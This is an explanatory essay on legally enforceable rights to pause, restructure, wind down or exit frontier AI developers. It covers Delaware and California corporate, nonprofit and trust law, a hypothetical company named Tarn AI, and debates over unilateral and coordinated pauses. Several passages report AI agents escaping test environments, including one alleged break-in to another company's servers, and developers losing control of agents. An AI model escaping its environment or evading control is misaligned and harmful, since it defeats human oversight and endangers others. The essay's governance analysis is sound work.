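# Enforceable rights to pause, wind down or exit a frontier AI developer

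## What a right to stop an AI developer consists of

A right to stop an AI developer is a legally enforceable power, held by someone outside the company's management, to pause, restructure or wind down the company. Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A pause temporarily halts the training, internal use or release of a model and leaves the company intact. A restructuring changes the company's ownership, control, legal form or purpose while the business carries on. A wind-down brings the business to an orderly end. A related power, the exit right, lets an investor, worker or supplier withdraw money, labour or supply on set terms. Whether anyone holds such a power depends mostly on American law, chiefly that of Delaware, California and New York.

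Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November. Of the report's two dozen or more sources, some thought the problem fixable, others wanted training to stop, and some feared that executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it may hold back even if doing so hurts the company. Company leaders have also asked for outside power over the pace of development. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes giving government the power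 to prevent or discourage the deployment of models that carry a serious risk of catastrophe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation that would put evaluators inside companies and set speed limits on AI that improves itself, though he still considers an outright stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits the same month, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. These are requests for public law, and in September the federal government was in no hurry to grant them, according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Until Congress acts, an outsider who wants to stop a particular company must rely mainly on that company's own legal documents and on state law.

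### Companies, nonprofits, PBCs and trusts

Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board of directors of an ordinary company manages the business or directs those who do. Stockholders elect the directors and, in most cases, can remove them by majority vote without giving a reason. Some major transactions, including dissolution, also need the stockholders' consent. But owning shares does not entitle anyone to order the end of a training run. Directors owe duties of care and loyalty to the corporation and its stockholders, according to *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide to its corporate law, and courts defer to the business judgment of directors who meet those duties.

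A board that wants to pause a model can vote for a pause, so the difficulty arises when the board does not want one. The board can also delegate the decision to a committee of directors, although such a committee may not put a dissolution to the stockholders.

As an exception to the Delaware rule, a company's certificate of incorporation (the founding document, or charter, that it files with the state) may transfer some of the board's powers to another person. It may also let holders of one class of shares elect particular directors, and may give those directors more votes than their colleagues. A share in such a class often has no economic value and exists to give its holder this power. Anyone designing a right to stop an AI developer will probably start with these provisions.

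A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance three things under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter: the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Variant's *AI Governance*, a commentary by an investment fund, treats a 2010 case as the clearest illustration of why PBCs exist. In that case, the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's main court for corporate disputes, struck down a takeover defence that the founders of Craigslist had used against a minority stockholder, eBay. The court held that directors of an ordinary company could not protect its "culture" at the stockholders' expense.

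The PBC form lets directors put safety ahead of revenue, but it does not give the public a way to make them do so. The same subchapter of the Delaware Code provides that directors owe no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. A director satisfies the balancing duty by making an informed and disinterested decision, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it, and only stockholders with holdings above a certain size may sue over the balance. Variant adds that no court has yet held a company to its public-benefit mission, about fifteen years after the first PBC statute, and that a simple majority of stockholders can drop the status. Variant has an investor's perspective, but the text of the statute supports its main complaint.

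A nonprofit has no stockholders to receive profits. In Delaware it is usually a nonstock corporation, in which a governing body acts as the board and any members take the place of stockholders. Its assets must serve its purpose, and because no owner has a financial reason to check that they do, the law gives that job to the state attorney general. In California, the Government Code's *Section 12598* (2024) gives the attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting charitable assets. Section 12591 lets the attorney general sue to secure compliance and bars courts from altering or ending a charitable trust unless the attorney general is a party. (California's statute uses "public benefit corporation" for a type of nonprofit unrelated to the for-profit PBC.) A nonprofit can also own shares in a company and vote them like any other stockholder, while its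 own board owes its duties to the charitable purpose.

The attorney general's charity powers cover only charitable assets. A state acting against a company that holds none has to rely on laws that apply to every business, such as those on consumer deception and public nuisance.

In a trust, trustees hold property and must use it for a beneficiary or a purpose. Delaware allows trusts that have only a purpose, and so no beneficiary to complain if the trustees neglect it. Under the current statute, as the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces it, the terms of the trust may appoint a person to enforce it. An earlier version, the Delaware Code's *Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2020), also provided for a court to appoint someone if the trust named nobody or the last enforcer had stopped serving. The purpose is hard to change, because the Delaware Code's *Administration of charitable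 trusts or noncharitable purpose trusts* (2023) allows changes only by listed routes, one of which applies when the purpose has become unlawful. If a purpose trust holds a special-class share in an AI company, the enforcer can hold the trustees to the trust's purpose when they use the share. Whether the trustees can stop the company depends on what the share allows, not on trust law.

### One company, four clauses

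Legal papers and public statements about AI safety contain several kinds of commitment that look alike until someone tries to use them. An invented company makes the differences easier to see. Tarn AI is a Delaware PBC, and an independent nonprofit, the Tarn Council, watches over its safety. The Council holds Tarn's only Class S share, which carries no claim on profits. Four clauses deal with dangerous models:

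1. In Tarn's published safety policy: "Tarn will pause any model that it judges too dangerous."
2. In a contract between Tarn and the Council: "Tarn shall send the Council a safety report thirty days before each release."
3. In Tarn's certificate of incorporation: "The holder of the Class S share shall elect three of Tarn's five directors."
4. Also in the certificate: "If the Evaluator certifies that a model has escaped its test environment, the holder of the Class S share may order Tarn to stop training and using that model for up to 180 days, and Tarn shall comply."

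A model escapes its test environment, and the Evaluator, an outside testing firm, certifies the escape. Tarn's chief executive thinks it was minor and wants to continue training.

The first clause is a voluntary promise, and it does not help the Council. Tarn decides whether the model is too dangerous, and it can rewrite the policy if the answer becomes inconvenient. Real promises often leave developers similar discretion. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This may well be sincere, but it leaves Anthropic to judge whether that condition is met and whether to stop. OpenAI's safety framework, as Variant quotes it, allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A promise can still have legal consequences. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is suing OpenAI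 partly on the ground that its assurances about safety were deceptive, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. But a claim of that sort belongs to the state and concerns whether the company misled people, so it would not entitle the Council to a pause.

The second clause gives the Council only a right to be told, and even that does not apply here, because Tarn plans no release and so owes no report. Had a release been near, the Council could have gone to court to obtain the report and then objected, but the board could still have gone ahead. Delaware law gives stockholders the same kind of right. A PBC must report to them at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit, but it need not publish the report unless its certificate or bylaws require it. Notice still has some value, because outsiders cannot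 act on what they do not know. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, as saying that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when the company has to make so little public.

The third clause, a power to choose directors, is much stronger. The Council can replace its three directors, and the new majority can vote for a pause. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of that company's directors, has a similar power. But the Council has to find three people willing to serve, and training continues in the meantime. The new directors would owe their duties to Tarn and its stockholders and have to exercise their own judgment, so the Council could not tell them how to vote, and they might agree with the chief executive that the escape was minor.

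Even when directors act decisively, their decision may not stand. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, he returned, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not a safety concern, so Stokel-Walker does not present the episode as a failed safety intervention. It is still relevant to appointment powers in general, because undoing the board's decision required no change to OpenAI's legal structure.

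Only the fourth clause gives the Council a right to stop something. Once the Evaluator has certified the escape, the Council can order the halt, whatever the chief executive thinks of the risk. If Tarn refuses, the Council can ask the Court of Chancery to enforce the certificate. The judge has to establish whether the Evaluator issued a certificate, the Council gave the order and Tarn obeyed, but need not decide how dangerous the model is. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee appears to have a similar power, since it can require the company to halt a release.

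The clause also covers only one model, and only for six months. It does not let the Council close Tarn, sell it or stop it from training a different model in the meantime.

### Five questions to ask of any such right

The four clauses differ in who holds the power, what triggers it, what it orders, who enforces it and who can override or amend it. The same five questions apply to any real arrangement.

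| | Promise | Notice right | Appointment power | Right to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds it? | Nobody outside Tarn | The Council | The Council, through its share | The Council, through its share |
| What triggers it? | Tarn's own judgment | A planned release | An election or a removal | The Evaluator's certificate |
| What does it order? | A pause, if Tarn agrees | Delivery of a report | Seats for three directors | A halt to one model for up to 180 days |
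| Who enforces it? | Nobody, unless the promise misled the public | A court, under the contract | A court, under the certificate | A court, under the certificate |
| Who can override or amend it? | Tarn alone | Tarn and the Council together | Tarn's board and stockholders, if the Council consents | Tarn's board and stockholders, if the Council consents |

The person who holds a right may not be the one who enforces it. Trustees can hold a share while a separate enforcer oversees them, and if a charity's board neglects a power, an attorney general can take the board to court. Someone who cares about a company's conduct, or is even harmed by it, may be neither holder nor enforcer, because courts hear only claimants with standing, the legal entitlement to bring a particular claim.

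Triggers depend on facts about the AI model that are mostly held by the company training it. Even a state with subpoena powers can struggle to obtain them. California alleges that OpenAI officials acknowledged losing control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered subpoenas largely with public material, blog posts and redacted correspondence (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). These are one side's allegations in a pending case. If they are even partly right, the Council was wise to have an outside firm certify the escape instead of waiting for Tarn to report it.

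The last row of the table is the easiest to overlook. The Council's consent protects it because, as Variant explains, a Delaware company cannot amend away the rights of a class of stock unless that class votes for the change. But a company can get around a right without amending it. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the terms gave a separate board of independent directors the power to protect its social mission. Twenty-five years later, a successor company removed the independent directors who held that power without formally revoking it, and the removal is still being litigated.

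Outsiders who have no right written down in advance must ask a court for an order under general law, as two suits filed in San Francisco in November 2026 do. On 12 November, four nonprofits asked the court to bar OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXSI from building or deploying new models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Public Citizen, one of the plaintiffs, described the target slightly more narrowly in its announcement, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026), as advanced systems that spread bioweapons and cyberattacks. The nonprofits rely on California's unfair competition law and say the threat has forced them to divert resources from other work. Four days later, Bonta sued OpenAI over a July incident in which one of its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging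 Face. According to Boone, he calls OpenAI a public nuisance and wants a judge to make it change its practices and surrender the profits from them, but does not seek to close the company.

Tarn's Council would need to show a judge a certificate and an order. The nonprofits must first show that they are entitled to sue, then prove that the companies broke the law, then convince the judge that a halt to new models is a fitting remedy. Bonta can more easily show that he is entitled to sue, since a state may enforce its own laws, but he too must prove a violation, and the judge would decide the terms of any order.

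## Choosing between a pause, a restructuring, a wind-down and an exit

If California wins its case against OpenAI, a judge will have to choose a remedy. Anyone who drafts a right to stop a developer makes the same choice years earlier, knowing less about the danger. A holder of that right who picks the wrong remedy can win in court and still leave the dangerous model running somewhere else.

### What each remedy does

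Training, internal use and release are separate activities, so an order to pause must specify which of them to stop. In November 2026, Anthropic began a small pause of its own by putting off pretraining, the first stage of training, for its latest model until January. The delay was at least six weeks, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted it, and that Anthropic would extend it if safety progress by January was not good enough. The company also committed not to use any new frontier model for research on better models for 14 days after training it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

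A pause is the fastest remedy, since a company can suspend a training run on the day it receives the order. The company keeps its staff, money, customers and existing models. A pause therefore suits a problem that more time could reduce, such as a security flaw or an unfinished test. It is much less effective against managers who intend to carry on as before once it ends.

People disagree about whether a company that stops can easily start again. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that AI development, once stopped, would stay stopped for an extremely long time, because people are unlikely to forget about something so useful. The pseudonymous wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that progress depends on self-reinforcing investment, that investors are easily scared off, and that a pause would probably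 bring on an AI winter. Both discuss a halt to AI development in general. For a short pause at one company, Grace's view seems more plausible. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay, although one day's trading in a newly listed stock is weak evidence about a year-long pause.

A restructuring might replace the directors, move shares to a nonprofit or rewrite the company's purpose, and training can continue unless someone separately orders a halt. A holder who already has the power to elect directors can act within days, but a change that needs a stockholder vote or a court order can take months or years. A restructuring can be reversed if the people then in control agree, but they may not. It makes sense when more responsible people could manage the models, but is of little use if nobody knows how to control them.

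A wind-down takes at least months and cannot be reversed once the staff have left and the computers have gone to other users. It addresses the danger from a company that cannot operate safely under any management, or that keeps breaking less severe orders.

An exit right may require the company to buy the holder's shares or release the holder from a contract, but it does not require the company to stop anything. Its effect on the company depends on how easily the company can replace what it loses. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November, so the departure of one investor would hardly slow it down. Scarce researchers are harder to replace. Much of the recent argument about leaving concerns them, under the name SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Vitalik Buterin (2026) defines SURA in *Contra Scott on SURA* as the view that an employee who believes a frontier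 company is recklessly building potentially world-ending technology should leave immediately and explain why to the media and governments. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that such departures obviously work. But employees can usually resign without a special right, so a drafter can add most by protecting what they would lose, such as unsold shares or the freedom to speak.

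| | Pause | Restructuring | Wind-down | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does it order? | A temporary halt to training, internal use or release | New control, ownership, form or purpose | An end to the business | Payment to the holder, or release from a contract |
| What does it leave in place? | The whole company | The models, staff and business | The assets, in other hands unless the order prevents it | The company, without the holder's money, labour or supply |
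| How fast does it work? | Hours or days | Days if the power already exists, otherwise months or years | Months or years | At once for many workers, on contract terms for investors |
| Can it be reversed? | Usually, though less easily as time passes | Yes, if the new controllers agree | Hardly ever | Sometimes, on new terms |
| Which danger does it answer? | A particular model, or safety work that has fallen behind | Managers or owners who cannot be trusted | A business that nobody can run safely | The holder's own part in the work |

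### Why dissolution may fail as a safety measure

Dissolution may be less decisive than it looks, because the ordinary procedure sells a company's assets to settle its debts and return what remains to its owners. A frontier AI developer's valuable assets include its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its training methods, and the buyers who can pay the most for them are likely to be other frontier developers. Those who run the sale have a strong incentive to accept the highest bid, because the proceeds go to creditors and stockholders.

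Rivals can hire the company's researchers, who are not assets it can sell. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered, generally does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor.

Suppose a court dissolves Tarn AI, the invented company whose model escaped its test environment, and a rival buys the weights and hires most of the team. Tarn's certificate of incorporation no longer binds anyone, and the Tarn Council's special share no longer exists. The team can continue training the model for an owner that has no obligations to the Council. The Council would have been better off with its 180-day halt.

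A wind-down can work as a safety measure, but it needs specific terms for the model weights because ordinary dissolution law does not provide them.

### Does the work simply move to rivals?

Even if Tarn destroyed its weights, rivals could take over its customers and hire its staff, which is the main objection to stopping a single developer. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that safety measures are costly, and that companies need a lead and some market power to afford them. If the leaders paused, he says, the companies behind would catch up, and everyone would take more risks. (Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent of it.) Anthropic takes a similar position about itself in *When AI builds itself*, where Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that one lab could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change which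 company was in front.

Some arithmetic helps to show how much the objection proves. **Illustration, with invented figures:** a developer does 30% of the world's hazardous AI work. It stops, and 80% of its work moves to other companies. They take on 24 points of the 30, so total hazardous work falls by 6 percentage points, from 100 to 94. In general:

reduction = developer's share × (1 − fraction that moves)

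The next table varies both figures and gives the reduction in percentage points. The share of work that moves to rivals can exceed 100% if they expand by more than the developer gave up, perhaps because its former customers now pay them and they spend the money on larger training runs.

| Developer's share | 50% moves | 80% moves | 100% moves | 120% moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
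| 30% | 15 | 6 | 0 | −6 |
| 50% | 25 | 10 | 0 | −10 |

Stopping can therefore still reduce harm even if the objection is largely right. If the displaced work is no more dangerous at rivals, the benefit disappears only when all of it moves to them. If rivals are more careless, less displacement is enough to cancel the benefit. In the original example, the 24 points that move would do as much harm as the original 30 if rivals' work were 25% more hazardous.

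The stop may also change how much hazardous work rivals do in the rest of their business, and this effect could easily outweigh the 6-point reduction. If the stop alarms rivals or their governments and they cut that work by a tenth, the total falls from 94 to about 85. If rivals see an opportunity and do a tenth more, the total rises to about 103, which is worse than if the developer had carried on. An increase of just over 6% would cancel the reduction. Much of the disagreement about shutdowns is about the size and direction of this effect.

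Work also takes time to move. Suppose rivals need six months to hire the staff and find the computers, and the 80% then moves all at once. Total work is 30 points lower for the first six months and 6 points lower after that, an average of 18 points over the first year. A regulator or a safety team might make good use of the six-month delay.

A company's lead matters as well as the volume of work, because a single company can build the first catastrophically dangerous model. Stopping the leading company delays that model by roughly the company's lead over the next one. Stopping a company in third place might not delay it at all. According to ABC News, Amodei puts the usual gap between American companies at a few months at most, and their usual lead over Chinese models at no more than a year. By comparison, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that an extra year or two before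 models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). He adds that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the danger from them.

The displacement objection concerns the hazard that comes from the race as a whole. Other hazards mostly do not pass to rivals when a company stops. If Tarn's model has escaped because of a fault in its training, a halt contains that model and does not pass the fault to a rival. The objection is therefore strong against closing a company to slow the industry, but weak against pausing a defective model.

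### The case for a voluntary shutdown

Dickens (2026) argues for the most drastic remedy in *A frontier AI company should shut down*, posted in June 2026 on the EA Forum and LessWrong, two online forums where people debate AI risk. He thinks one frontier company, no matter which, should close and announce that powerful AI could end the human race and that the company does not know how to make the technology safe.

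Dickens's case for a shutdown rests more on the signal it would send than on the work it would stop. If a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars gave up its business because it thought its product too dangerous, governments would find that harder to dismiss than another statement of concern. He writes that at least three companies have said something to the effect that they might prefer to slow down but that others would race ahead. If one of them stopped, the others might begin to see coordination as possible. He concedes that a shutdown would probably not lead to sensible regulation or an agreement between companies, but thinks it a better bet than racing ahead with some safety research on the side.

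He also answers two objections to closing. The first is that a closed company can do no safety research. He doubts that such research is reducing the risk of an AI takeover by much, and suggests that instead of closing, the company could spend its entire budget on safety and coordination until the money runs out. The second is that investors might sue. As he understands it, a PBC such as Anthropic could lawfully shut itself down, and he has little patience for a company that would risk everyone's life to avoid a lawsuit.

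The replies under *A frontier AI company should shut down* on LessWrong are more practical. One commenter points out that the directors of a listed company may not own it, and that shareholders would have to agree to close it. Dickens's answer leaves a gap here, since even a PBC needs its stockholders' consent to dissolve. The same commenter asks what would stop employees from taking over the company, rivals from buying it or poaching its staff and intellectual property, or the government from nationalising it. Another expects Washington to demand the weights, chips and research on national-security grounds, so that the shutdown would hand everything to whoever had the best political connections. A third puts the odds of this at roughly even, and doubts that the government could assemble an organisation as capable as the one that had closed. None of them cites a precedent, so the replies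 are more useful for identifying what a drafter must plan for than for predicting what would happen.

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 but did not try to close the company. One reply misdescribes this as an attempted shutdown "around 2024" that failed because Microsoft was ready to hire the whole company. Microsoft did offer to hire the staff, which supports the reply's narrower point about poaching.

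Other critics doubt that a shutdown would send the intended signal. On the EA Forum, one reader of Dickens argues that outsiders would take a shutdown seriously only from OpenAI or Anthropic, and would see one at a smaller company as an excuse for losing money. Another predicts an intense backlash against AI safety among executives, researchers and politicians, citing the damage that Altman's dismissal did to AI safety's reputation in the technology industry. On LessWrong, a commenter imagines a rival's chief executive telling investors the next day that AI has become so powerful that a competitor has closed, and that his own company has a new technique for building it safely. In the terms of the illustration, these readers expect rivals to increase their hazardous work after the stop, whereas Dickens expects them to reduce it.

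Several commenters instead propose a freeze, in which the company would train no new frontier models but would keep selling the ones it has. It would keep its revenue and safety staff, it could still study its models, and investors would lose less. Aleksei Khvostov, on the EA Forum, asks whether the aim is "an exit from the company, or an exit from the race". Leaving the race would be enough for most of what Dickens wants, and a freeze also keeps the weights from being sold. But a company can lift a freeze the next year, so it gives up less than it would in a shutdown, and the signal is probably less convincing.

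*What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, another LessWrong post, proposes a still milder step, in which Anthropic alone would stop improving its models for three months and let outsiders verify that it had. The hope is that OpenAI and Google DeepMind would feel enormous pressure to follow, since both companies' leaders have said they would stop if others did. One commenter replies that Anthropic could do this only once and that it would be very unlikely to lead to a global pause. Another expects it to work better later, when more researchers at more companies share the worry. Anthropic's six-week delay does not show whether such a pause would work, because it postpones one stage of training for one model while other work continues.

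Dickens sees a minimal chance that any company will close under present circumstances. But he asks companies that say they would shut down in some situations what the conditions are, how anyone will know when they are met, and why the public should believe the company will follow through. One LessWrong commenter suggests that a company about to go public should first adopt safeguards that preserve its option to close. A right to stop could do this, and could give the decision to someone who would not lose a fortune by making it.

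### Pacing the whole industry

If the danger comes from competition between developers, the natural remedy is one that applies to all of them. In July 2026, employees of several leading companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, stating that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and called for coordination to slow it, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

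Amodei supports pacing but opposes a general pause. By pacing he means that companies take enough time to make each model safe and let outside evaluators check that they have, while training and technical progress continue. He objects to a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because the benefits of AI are great, and because he believes people can build it safely. His plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* is to start with evaluators inside each company, then set common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. He notes that some coordination between companies is legally difficult and needs government support.

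Pacing reduces displacement because when every developer faces the same limit, fewer of them can take up work that one gives up. Amodei's argument about authoritarian states is also strong while Chinese developers are only months behind, since a long halt confined to American companies could use up their whole lead.

But Amodei may be asking for too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and would resume slowly only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race. They disagree mainly about how long alignment will take. Domestic pacing could provide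 much of the time needed if alignment takes a year or two, but not if it takes a decade.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. A leader's interest in slowing its rivals is a good reason to give the power to set the pace to someone outside the industry, though it does not make the proposal wrong.

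A coordinated pause would be hard to arrange. Favaro and Clark say it needs several well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others have done so. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that secretly continued could take the lead. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes the proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, but the value of this conditional promise is uncertain until such verification exists.

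People on both sides of the SURA dispute would like a coordinated pause. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who opposes SURA, as preferring a mutual pause that includes governments, followed by a pause among the companies most concerned about alignment. The two sides disagree about what to do if neither happens. According to Buterin, Alexander wants to keep open a plan in which the more careful companies race to build dangerous AI first and use their lead to make it safe. Buterin replies that this amounts to the same thing as an openly domineering race for supremacy, because in both cases people who consider themselves the good guys accelerate.

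Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes an option between stopping alone and waiting for everyone to stop. One company stops training frontier models and moves its staff to alignment and product work, then resumes training if its pause does not lead others to pause. The company defines the pause to suit its own teams, which makes it easier to carry out than an agreed industry standard, and it risks losing some months rather than its whole competitive position. Irving admits that the company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether rivals have responded, and that companies tend not to act on such evidence. An outside holder of the right to pause might do better, but only if the terms of that right define what counts as a response and set a deadline for it.

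### Matching the remedy to the danger

A workable rule is to identify the source of the danger and choose the mildest remedy that would reduce it even if the company's rivals carried on. If the danger comes from a particular model or from unfinished safety work, the holder should have a right to a pause. If it comes from the people in charge, the holder should have a right to replace them, and to a pause in the meantime so that they cannot finish the training run first. A wind-down is for a business that nobody can run safely, and only on terms that prevent the sale of the model weights. An exit right suits a holder who wants no further part in the work, or whose money, labour or supplies the company could not easily replace.

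If the danger is the race between AI developers, a right over a single company is not enough. A drafter should expect such a right to do no more than gain a few months or make the company's promise to join a coordinated pause believable.

The holder often cannot tell at first which of these dangers it faces. An escape might be an accident, a sign of careless management or evidence that nobody can control the technology. This is the best reason for graduated remedies, which begin with a pause and become more severe as the evidence accumulates. Tarn's certificate might provide for four stages:

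1. If the Evaluator certifies an escape, the Council may halt the training, use and copying of that model for up to 180 days.
2. If the Evaluator cannot certify by then that Tarn has corrected the cause, the halt continues and extends to every model that Tarn trained in the same way.
3. If Tarn breaks the halt or conceals evidence, the Council may replace the whole board.
4. If the new board cannot obtain a clean certificate within a year, the Council may require a wind-down in which nobody may sell the weights.

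The more harm a mistaken step would do, the more proof it requires. A wind-down requires more proof than a pause because it cannot be undone, whereas a needless pause would delay Tarn by some months. But acting in stages gives a hostile management time to prepare for the next stage, so the first stage forbids copying the model as well as training it.

Favaro and Clark write that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The same is true of each stage here. The condition for lifting the pause should follow from its purpose. If the Council wants to draw other companies into a slowdown, it makes sense to let Tarn resume when they refuse, as Irving proposes. If the Council wants to contain a model that has escaped, Tarn should resume only when the fault is corrected, whatever its rivals are doing.

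## Choosing a holder whom a court will hear

Each stage of Tarn's graduated right begins with a certificate from the Evaluator or a decision by the Tarn Council. If Tarn ignores an order, someone has to take the company to court, and the judge will ask whether that person has standing before considering the model. Federal courts require a real injury that the defendant caused and a ruling could remedy. State courts have their own rules, and many statutes limit who may bring a given claim. Fear of what AI might do to everyone is rarely enough, since judges usually leave grievances shared by the whole public to legislatures.

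A holder also needs a way to find out what is happening inside the company, enough money to sue a very rich opponent, and the will to do so. One holder seldom has all these advantages. For example, an engineer may know exactly how a model escaped but have no legal claim, while an attorney general with a strong claim may learn of the escape only from press reports.

### Why charity law leaves most suits to the attorney general

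The beneficiaries of a family trust have good reason to watch the trustees, because any money that goes missing is theirs. A charity benefits the public, or a large and changing part of it, so no single person has the same reason to watch or the same right to complain. If everyone who might benefit could sue, a charity's directors could face endless lawsuits from people who disliked their decisions. Traditionally, the attorney general sues on everyone's behalf instead. The public that an AI charity serves can be unusually large. OpenAI's nonprofit, for example, exists to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, so hardly anyone has a special interest in its work beyond the one everyone shares.

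An attorney general does not have to show a personal loss, can demand documents and has public money to spend. Section 12596 of California's Government Code also gives the state's attorney general ten years to sue over a charitable trust, while a private claimant may have only three.

But an attorney general can choose not to sue. The office has limited staff and many other charities to supervise, and may expect more from negotiation than from a trial. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta, California's attorney general, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets during a planned restructuring. OpenAI told him in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petitioners' main positions had no factual or legal basis. The petitioners could not make him sue, and he and his Delaware counterpart negotiated changes and let the restructuring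 go ahead that October.

California also allows lawsuits by some people who have closer ties to the charity than the public does. The leading case is Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1964. A minority of the college's trustees objected to the majority's plan to switch from teaching osteopathy to teaching conventional medicine. Until then, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California, according to the history in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 ruling in Elon Musk's case against OpenAI. The California Supreme Court let the trustees sue. It saw no reason why others should not supplement the attorney general's power, and it thought the risk of harassing lawsuits came from the general public, not from the few people already responsible for running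 the charity.

A dissenting director is probably the best-informed claimant, but is also easy to remove. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, lost their seats when he returned a few days later, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). In Turner v. Victoria (2023), the California Supreme Court limited the effect of removal by holding that a director who sues before losing the seat may continue the case afterwards. This protection does not cover a director who resigns before suing.

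Donors may count among the people with a special interest in a charity. In L.B. Research and Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation, a 2005 case that the ruling on FindLaw relies on, a donor had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery. The terms of the gift required the university to use the professorship for basic research and sent the money to another medical school if the university did not comply. A California court of appeal let the donor enforce those terms even though the attorney general could have done so. A donor who wants a say over an AI charity would do well to write similar conditions into the gift and name who receives the money if the charity breaks them.

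The attorney general can also make a private person a "relator", who may then sue in the state's place. Under California's rules, the relator bears the cost, and the attorney general can take over the case or end it at any time. This arrangement helps when the state lacks the money to sue, but it doesn't help when the attorney general is unwilling to have the case brought.

These exceptions come from California law, but OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation headquartered in California, so which state's law governs a given claim is open to argument. OpenAI noted the dispute in its letter to Bonta but chose not to address it, saying that it was cooperating with both states.

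### What the stockholders of a PBC can sue for

An ordinary PBC is not a charity, so no donor or attorney general supervises its public benefit. Delaware leaves that to the stockholders but makes it hard for them to win in court. Section 365 of the state's corporation law, which contains the directors' balancing duty, protects almost any informed and disinterested decision. Under the same section, owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest, so a plaintiff cannot win merely by showing that a release would earn the directors a fortune through their shares.

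Section 367 limits who may bring such a claim. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they sue. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the plaintiffs need either 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. For a very large company, the $2 million threshold is far lower. OpenAI, which had not yet listed its shares, was worth about $852 billion in May 2026, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). Plaintiffs would therefore have needed shares worth about $17 billion, which nearly no one held except the company's nonprofit parent, Microsoft and a few other large investors.

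At Anthropic the threshold fell to $2 million when the company went public. At the offer price of $83 a share, the calculation is:

$2,000,000 ÷ $83 ≈ 24,100 shares

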